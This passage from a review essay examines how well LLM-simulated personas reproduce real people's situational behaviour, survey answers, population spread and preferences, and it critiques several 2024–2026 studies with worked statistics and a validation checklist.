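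Such a persona violates the first assumption, so the proposition doesn't apply to it. Harry and Feng accept this for personas built from someone's own behaviour in several situations. But that exception is hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion that richer personas cannot correct the problem. A richer persona can correct it if the added detail describes how the person acts in different situations.

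Their own design faces the same limit. It stores a person's attributes and a fixed list of possible identities, and a rule selects one identity for each situation. If S is everything stored about the person, including the list, then

Y = f(S, select(S, X), X) + ε,

which depends only on stored information, the situation and noise. By Harry and Feng's own definition, a system remains a fixed-persona system if its extra steps read only the persona and the situation. Counting the list of identities as part of the persona puts their design in that family too. If the rule selects identities partly at random, the randomness is more noise. Unless somebody has stored information about how Joan in particular reacts, the selection can't match her any better than a fixed persona can.

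The proposition therefore implies only that a persona cannot match a person's own reactions without any information about them, and it does not rule out fixed personas in general. It applies fully to traits and demographics drawn at random, however well a model writes them up. It leaves open how much interviews and long questionnaires reveal. Digital twins built from unchanging records did recover some of people's question-specific deviations, although moving between survey questions is a much smaller change of situation than going from work to a party. A memory of dated events could also contain relevant information if it records what someone did on different occasions.

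Harry and Feng also work out what happens if the assumptions hold only approximately. If the persona reveals an amount of information ε₁ about Δ, and the situation reveals ε₂, then

|Cov(simulated R, Δ)| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂) ÷ 2),

where M is the largest possible size of a departure. They conclude that a small leak allows only a small correlation. That is right for simple bell-shaped data, but this formula is too loose to show it. Suppose departures can be as large as 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their covariance then can't exceed 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under any circumstances. A fact that correlates at only 0.14 with Δ reveals about 0.01 units of information, for which the formula gives a limit of 1.13. A limit more than four times the largest possible value rules out nothing.

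An explicit identity may still be useful, because a model may miss a rule in the middle of a long persona but follow it when a separate step gives it the relevant line. Experiments are needed to test whether this helps.

### The Reddit test

Harry and Feng's first experiment used posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each in a different community (subreddit). A program had scored the language of every post on the Big Five and on 21 other dimensions, such as values and attitudes to risk. They turned each user's five most unusual scores on those 21 dimensions into a persona. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, rate how extraverted, agreeable and so on it was "coming across" as that person.

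The researchers compared three versions. The first had only the persona, and the second also named the subreddit. The third added an active identity, such as "Quiet Withdrawn" or "Expansive Engaged". To create the identities, they sorted users with similar scores into six groups, treated the largest group as a neutral default and wrote a description for each of the other five. The program chose an identity based on its combined fit with the user and the subreddit.

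The table shows the share of the variation that lies between people, after a correction for having only three posts each.

| Trait | Real posts | Persona only | Persona and subreddit | With active identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Neuroticism | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
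| Openness | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The version with active identities came closest to the real posts on all five traits. It matched them almost exactly on extraversion but was still far off on the other four. Its average share of 0.29 makes it look more accurate than it was, because the negative share for neuroticism offsets the high shares for other traits. (A negative share means that a simulated person's three ratings differed from each other more than chance would predict.) Its shares were typically 0.37 away from the real ones, compared with 0.79 for the persona given the subreddit.

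The persona-only prompt never mentioned the subreddit, so the model answered the same prompt for all three posts, and its ratings could differ only by chance. That makes it an unfair test of how fixed personas handle different situations. The second version is the proper comparison, and its between-person share of 0.80 suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the written traits far too much weight relative to the situation.

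The improvement from adding identities is also easy to produce. The descriptions contain phrases such as "socially confident" and "calm rather than anxious", which are close to the traits the model then rated. Switching descriptions between posts makes a simulated person vary, even if the wrong person becomes withdrawn in the wrong place. Randomly chosen identities would also lower the between-person share, but Harry and Feng didn't include that comparison.

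The 1% share in the real posts isn't a good target for people in general either. At that level, the formula for averages implies that each person would need about 680 posts to reach the 0.9 correlation Fleeson found between weekly averages. A short post may reveal much more about its topic than about its author, and scores based on word choice are noisy. The experiment also measured people and the model differently. It scored people on the wording of their finished posts, while the model rated itself without writing a post.

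The test of person-specific signal compared the simulated departures with Δ in about 4,570 cases per trait. The average correlations were all close to zero, at 0.026 for the persona alone, 0.025 with the subreddit and 0.004 with an active identity. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it can't rank the three versions. Even a perfect simulation would score well below 1, since Δ includes whatever was peculiar to a single post.

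Harry and Feng suggest that the small positive correlations arose because personas and freely chosen subreddits revealed a little about how users react. That can't explain the result for the persona-only version, which wasn't given the subreddit but still had statistically significant correlations for three traits. The calculation is a more likely cause, because averages based on so few posts may leave some of each person's general level in the departures. The near-zero result for the persona-only version also doesn't test whether a persona can contain information about someone's reactions, because the model wasn't given a situation to react to.

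### The clinical-trial survey

The second experiment tried to reproduce a survey that Harry and other colleagues published in March 2026, after Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ended. They showed 829 Black adults in the United States one of four advertisements for a trial testing whether fresh groceries lower blood pressure. The headlines stressed advancing science, helping Black communities, improving one's own blood pressure, or receiving free groceries or cash. People rated from 1 to 5 how appealing the advertisement was, and how willing they were to take part and to recommend the trial. The survey also measured their trust in the healthcare system.

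No headline did significantly better than the others overall. But compared with the science headline, the blood-pressure headline did worse among people with high or low trust than among people with medium trust. The effect was negative for both groups on all three ratings, and three of these six effects were statistically significant.

Harry and Feng simulated 6,632 people with the same mix of demographics. In the first version, the fixed persona included a sentence about trust, such as "you generally distrust medical institutions and clinical research". The second added a sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The third left out the trust sentence and gave each persona one of six identities. The most important identity, "Medical Skeptic", was wary of research institutions. The program activated it with a base probability of 70% for people with low trust, 35% for medium trust and 15%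 for high trust.

| Rating and level of trust | Real survey (log-odds) | Fixed persona (points) | With theme sentence (points) | With active identity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, high trust | −0.87 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Appeal, low trust | −0.92 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| Take part, high trust | −0.88 | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.01 |
| Take part, low trust | −0.70 | −0.04 | +0.33 | +0.24 |
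| Recommend, high trust | −0.56 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Recommend, low trust | −1.03 | −0.08 | +0.33 | +0.18 |

The survey and the simulations use different units, so only the signs can be compared. The fixed persona got five of the six signs right, the version with the theme sentence got none, and the version with active identities got two, both for values that were almost zero. Guessing would get three right on average.

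This is weak evidence for the fixed persona, because adding one sentence reversed the signs of five of its six effects. The signs changed mainly because the sentence raised the average appeal of the science headline among people with medium trust from 3.09 to 3.49, and all six effects are measured against that group. When Harry and Feng compared the blood-pressure headline with the other three together, the fixed persona matched only two or three signs.

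The version with active identities failed for a clearer reason. Trust affected the chance of becoming a Medical Skeptic in the same way for all four advertisements, so this identity couldn't make trust matter differently for the blood-pressure headline. It did make ratings rise with trust, as expected, from an average appeal of 2.41 to 3.42. Harry and Feng then strengthened the link between trust and scepticism for the blood-pressure headline, but the signs matched no better. A rule that makes people steadily less sceptical as their trust rises can't easily produce lower ratings at both low and high trust.

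The model did act out whatever identity it received. By chance, 479 personas answered both as a Medical Skeptic and under another identity. As skeptics, they rated the advertisement's appeal 1.76 points lower and their willingness to recommend the trial 2.44 points lower than they did under the other identity. This shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 follows an instruction to be wary, but not that the program made the right people wary at the right time.

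The survey couldn't have shown that anyway, because each respondent saw only one of the four advertisements, and no one knows how they would have reacted to the other three. Its central result is about how people with different levels of trust react to different headlines.

### Lasting beliefs and current states in Emergi-PersonaOS

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergi-PersonaOS*, also separate what lasts from what is active now, but they let both change. Their system stores lasting "beliefs" at McAdams's three levels, from traits to the life story. For each turn of a conversation, a language model works out a current state from these beliefs, the previous state and the evidence at hand:

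current state = F(beliefs, previous state, situation and relevant memories).

In his current state, a character might feel inferior, want to defend himself and be unusually blunt. His reply comes from this state, and his stored beliefs don't change. A separate review can change those beliefs later if enough events support it.

Fu and colleagues tested the system on one fictional character, the boy genius in the television series *Young Sheldon*, and didn't compare it with real people. The system built his beliefs from the first season, then replied as him in 48 scenes from the next six seasons. The same model that ran the system rated the replies from 0 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness to the character and fit with the situation. The full system scored 4.48. A static persona with the same three levels of beliefs, but no later updates or memories of earlier episodes, scored 4.45. With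 only the trait level, the score was 3.76.

The reviews did produce a small example of a persona with if-then rules. After the third season, the system added to the character's beliefs that when his family overrules him or can't support him, he stops confronting them and accepts the situation for now, while still arguing his case with facts. In new scenes written to test this rule, the score for following it rose from 0.43 to 0.96. The model can evidently follow a conditional rule written into a persona, but the system had to find the rule in a record of the character's past actions.

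## For which purposes are such personas good enough?

A simulated Joan who doesn't change with the situation as the real Joan does may still be useful, depending on what the user wants to learn. It matters whether the user only needs the simulated people to include every kind of person, or also needs each kind in the right proportion.

Suppose 950 of a shop's 1,000 customers order through its app, 45 use its website and 5 call from a landline. Three simulated customers, one of each kind, are enough to find out that the new ordering system has no phone number. They cover the range of customers, but the shop can't use them to estimate how many people it needs to answer the phone. That estimate requires a representative simulation, in which about one customer in 200 calls. But a representative sample can miss rare customers, since 25 customers picked at random would include no landline caller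 88% of the time (0.995²⁵).

### Persona Generators

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at Google DeepMind to widen coverage. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 questionnaires on subjects ranging from conspiracy theories to Viking warriors. Each usually measures two or three attitudes, which serve as axes. For example, one about AI taking over office work measures how threatening and how promising people find it.

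A persona generator is a program that produces 25 personas from the subject and the axes. It decides roughly where each persona should stand on each axis, then expands this into a full description. An open model, Gemma 3 27B, writes the personas and answers the questionnaire as each of them. Each persona is then treated as a point in a space, with its average answer on each axis as a coordinate.

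The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error. A language model proposes a change to the generator's code, such as an instruction to create personas with internal contradictions, and AlphaEvolve keeps the versions that score best on any of six measures. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the best generators on ten questionnaires that had not been used in the search.

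| Measure | Evolved generator | Best alternative | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of the space close to some persona) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Volume of the smallest convex shape around all the points | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Average distance between personas | 2.72 | 2.56 | 0.92 |
| Radius of the largest empty region (lower is better) | 2.68 | 2.76 | 3.61 |
| Distance from an even spread (KL divergence, lower is better) | 10.1 | 11.9 | 24.7 |

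The sixth measure is the distance between the two most similar personas, which penalises near-duplicates. Using several measures makes it harder to cheat. For example, a generator could enclose a large volume by putting a few extreme personas in the corners, but this would leave the middle empty.

Personas get these scores partly because their descriptions state their answers. For example, the description of a former electrician includes the line "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and threat appraisal is one of the two attitudes that the questionnaire measures. The search also tended to replace childhood memories with explicit beliefs and decision rules. That makes sense for spreading answers along known axes, but it doesn't show that the personas would differ realistically on anything else.

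A comparison with 1,000 real people's Big Five answers is more informative. The evolved personas covered 63% of the range of real profiles, compared with 54% for the best alternative and 91% for a separate group of real people. They also came closer to the real proportions, with a KL divergence of 0.99 against 2.16. Widening coverage made the personas more representative here because the other methods produced too many similar, agreeable people. But the real answers came from an online personality test, so they may not represent any country's population.

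None of this tests how accurately a persona can simulate an individual, because no persona represents a particular real person. The comparison also uses only five trait scores, which are identical for Joan and Petra.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a population with full coverage can always be resampled to match real proportions. To do that, the user has to know those proportions, and resampling corrects only the axes that someone has measured. It also wastes personas. Suppose 100 personas are split equally among four kinds of people who make up 85%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the real population. If w is the weight each persona needs, the sample is worth only

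(Σw)² ÷ Σw² ≈ 34

equally weighted personas.

### Stress-testing an AI product

Coverage matters most when a developer is looking for ways a product could fail. A false alarm wastes some time, and the developer can often confirm a real problem by checking the product. In one of the DeepMind team's tests, simulated people shown an AI assistant's standard plan for moving to London pointed out that deposits were due before the first salary and that visa timelines clashed with school enrolment.

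The evolved generator's personas raised 79% of the problems found by any method, compared with 74% for the best alternative. On a meal-delivery app the lead was smaller, 77% against 74%, and within the margin of error. But simulated people supplied the entire list of problems. A better test would collect complaints from real customers and count how many of those complaints the personas had raised.

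Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *MatrAIx* for using simulated users much more widely. They built 8.3 billion persona records, each described by up to 1,290 attributes, and released about a million. Roughly 600,000 of those draw on real material such as survey answers, biographies and product reviews. They note that a study with real people can take weeks, while simulated users can return first results within hours. A developer can also test every change to a product on the same simulated users. They argue that even imperfect simulated users can expose problems before a product's release if they are diverse enough.

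That argument reasonably supports using personas to find problems, but not to predict how common those problems are. When about 1,000 personas chose between free and paid plans for the software Notion, 23% chose a paid plan with Claude Opus 4.8 playing them, 76% with GPT 5.5 and 94% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Billions of persona records can't fix this, because the differences come from the model playing the personas. Li and colleagues recommend checking important findings with several models, and with real people before applying them to a real population.

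Their best-known figure is a persona-adherence rate of 91.5%. The test covered ten style choices, such as using emojis, being polite or commenting code. Claude Opus 4.8 played personas with opposite settings for these choices in 400 trials across surveys, chats, websites and apps. Another copy of Opus 4.8 judged that the behaviour matched the setting in 366 trials, and no human checked its verdicts.

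The rate measures how well a model follows a description, not how closely its behavior resembles a real person's. A caricature who uses emojis in every message would score perfectly, while a real emoji user who leaves them out of a message to the bank might fail. The rate also depends on the model. It fell to 79% when GPT-5.6-sol played the personas, and that model was never long-winded when its persona was supposed to be.

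A model that follows a persona's style instructions may not use the rest of the persona. In a check, personas run on GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 reported their own age group correctly about 16% and 17% of the time, no better than chance, while those run on Haiku 4.5 were right every time.

Li and colleagues propose a test of how closely a persona resembles a real person. A program would build a persona from the first half of a real conversation, then use it to predict what the person wrote next. Comparing those predictions with ones made using someone else's persona, and using no persona, would show how much the persona contributed. The researchers haven't run this test yet.

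### Pretesting a survey or a message

Pretesting a survey to find questions that people misunderstand requires respondents who misread things in the range of ways real people do. Simulated respondents are poorly suited to this because they tend to be better informed and more careful than real ones. If they find a question confusing, it probably needs rewriting, but real people may still misunderstand a question that simulated respondents find clear.

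To help choose between two messages, a simulation has to get at least the direction of the difference between their average effects right. Choosing a message for each group also requires realistic differences between groups, and models often exaggerate these. Working out how many participants to recruit is harder still, because even simulations based on interviews greatly exaggerated the size of experimental effects.

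An easy first check is to ask the same questions without any personas. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues did this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and more than 2,300 American respondents. They gave two small open models up to eight demographic facts about each person. Adding these facts changed the share of exactly correct answers from 37.0% to 36.6% in Llama 2 13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% in Qwen3 4B. Neither change was statistically significant, and random guessing would score 27.3%.

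The largest changes tended to occur in small groups. For example, Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39% to 31%. Newer models may do better, but the comparison is worth repeating with any model. If personas barely change the answers, a survey of 2,000 simulated people mostly repeats one model's default answers.

### Simulating a society

Missing variety does the most damage when simulated people influence one another. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom would join a riot once enough others had. The first person needs nobody else, the second needs one other rioter, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

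If everyone instead has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody starts a riot. A simulation with the right average would therefore get the outcome wrong.

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should limit simulations to questions that can be answered despite the agents' lack of variety. They suggest asking whether the question would still be answerable if every agent behaved like the average person. The question of whether a market can reach a stable price might pass this test, but questions about inequality, polarisation, tipping points or the influence of minorities usually fail it because they depend on how people differ.

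Many researchers don't check whether their simulated people are good enough for their purpose. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies published from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents' behaviour with that of people, and all of these looked at averages. Only nine examined the spread of behaviour, and seven of those found less variety than among people. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on variety, but only four of these checked both the average and the spread.

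When a simulation gets the average right but has too little spread, Wu and colleagues would still accept conclusions about broad patterns. They are more doubtful about exact proportions and the stories of individual agents. In one experiment, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the numbers people favoured most, such as 33 and 50, but seldom chose the less popular ones. A researcher could learn which strategies are common, but not how many people use the rare ones. If the average is wrong too, researchers may learn very little about real people from the simulation.

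The reviewed studies mostly used older models, so they don't show that the problem is permanent. Personas based on interviews and surveys have since come fairly close to the human spread. But the right spread isn't always enough. In Granovetter's riot example, changing the second person's threshold from one to two hardly affects the average or the spread, yet the riot stops after one person. This supports limiting claims to broad patterns even when a simulated population matches the human average and spread.

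### Producing preferences to train a model

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) describe a testbed that was an early attempt to produce synthetic preferences with personas. They combined American census records with randomly sampled Big Five scores and had GPT-4 fill in further details, which gave them 1,586 personas.

GPT-4 then answered questions on controversial topics without seeing a persona and rewrote each answer to suit one, producing 317,200 pairs of answers. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 judged the pairs while playing the personas, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

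To check the method, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas when choosing between answers. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed well with theirs. But the participants were guessing what somebody else would prefer, so the result shows that people and GPT-4 interpret the descriptions similarly, not that real people who fit them would make the same choices.

Training an assistant to serve people with different values requires a realistic spread of preferences, linked to the right kinds of people. If the assistant is supposed to adapt to each user, the simulated preferences must also match those of individuals. Recent evidence suggests that synthetic preferences may be too uniform. *TaP* (2025) reports that language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 comparisons between answers, while human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. *TaP* treats the models'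 agreement as a sign of reliability, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that human disagreement partly reflects different values. If so, more uniform labels would leave some of those values out.

Models may also favour text like their own. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones. Training them on human data reduced this bias the most and removed it in the smaller model.

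Real human preferences don't solve the whole problem, because developers usually combine them into a single reward model, a program that scores answers during training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that this averaging erases conflicting preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A standard reward model gives A a lead of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, the usual training objective leads to

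odds of A over B = e^(0.41 ÷ β),

where β controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

Both human and synthetic preferences can therefore narrow what a model learns. None of these results directly compares the range of values in two models that differ only in which kind of preferences they were trained on.

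### A check to run before relying on a simulation

Published studies often give too little information to judge whether their personas suit the purpose. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences. Of these, 43% aimed to represent an unspecified "general population", and only 35% discussed how representative their personas were, which is much easier than testing it. The paper proposes a checklist for researchers to state the task, the target population and the source of the personas.

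A user can learn more from a small human sample. For example, a council might plan to ask 2,000 simulated residents to rate their support for a parking charge from 0 to 100. It would first ask 30 real homeowners and 30 real renters, and ask them again two weeks later. It would then simulate those 60 people using the method planned for the 2,000, leaving their answers to this question out of the personas.

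| Check | Human figure | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average support | 52 | 55 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 24.5 | 9 |
| Gap between homeowners and renters | 10 | 24 |
| Typical error in predicting a person (root mean square) | 25.2, using the other residents' average | 25.9 |
| Correlation with people's first answers | 0.70, using their second answers | 0.25 |

The simulated average is close enough that the council could reasonably use it as a first estimate of overall support. With 60 people and a standard deviation of about 25, the human average is itself uncertain by about 6 points either way.

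The simulation is unsuitable for comparing homeowners with renters, because it more than doubles the gap between them and produces far too little disagreement within each group. It is also unsuitable for predicting individual residents' answers, since predicting the average answer for everyone works slightly better. The simulation recovers only about 9% of the stable differences between people (0.25² ÷ 0.70).

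If the council's personas have randomly sampled traits, they don't correspond to particular residents, so only the first three checks apply. The council should also run the simulation twice to see how much of its variety is random.

Sixty people are enough to reveal large errors in the average or the spread, but too few to measure individual fidelity precisely. In a sample this size, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.47, so the council would need more people, and preferably more questions, to narrow that range.
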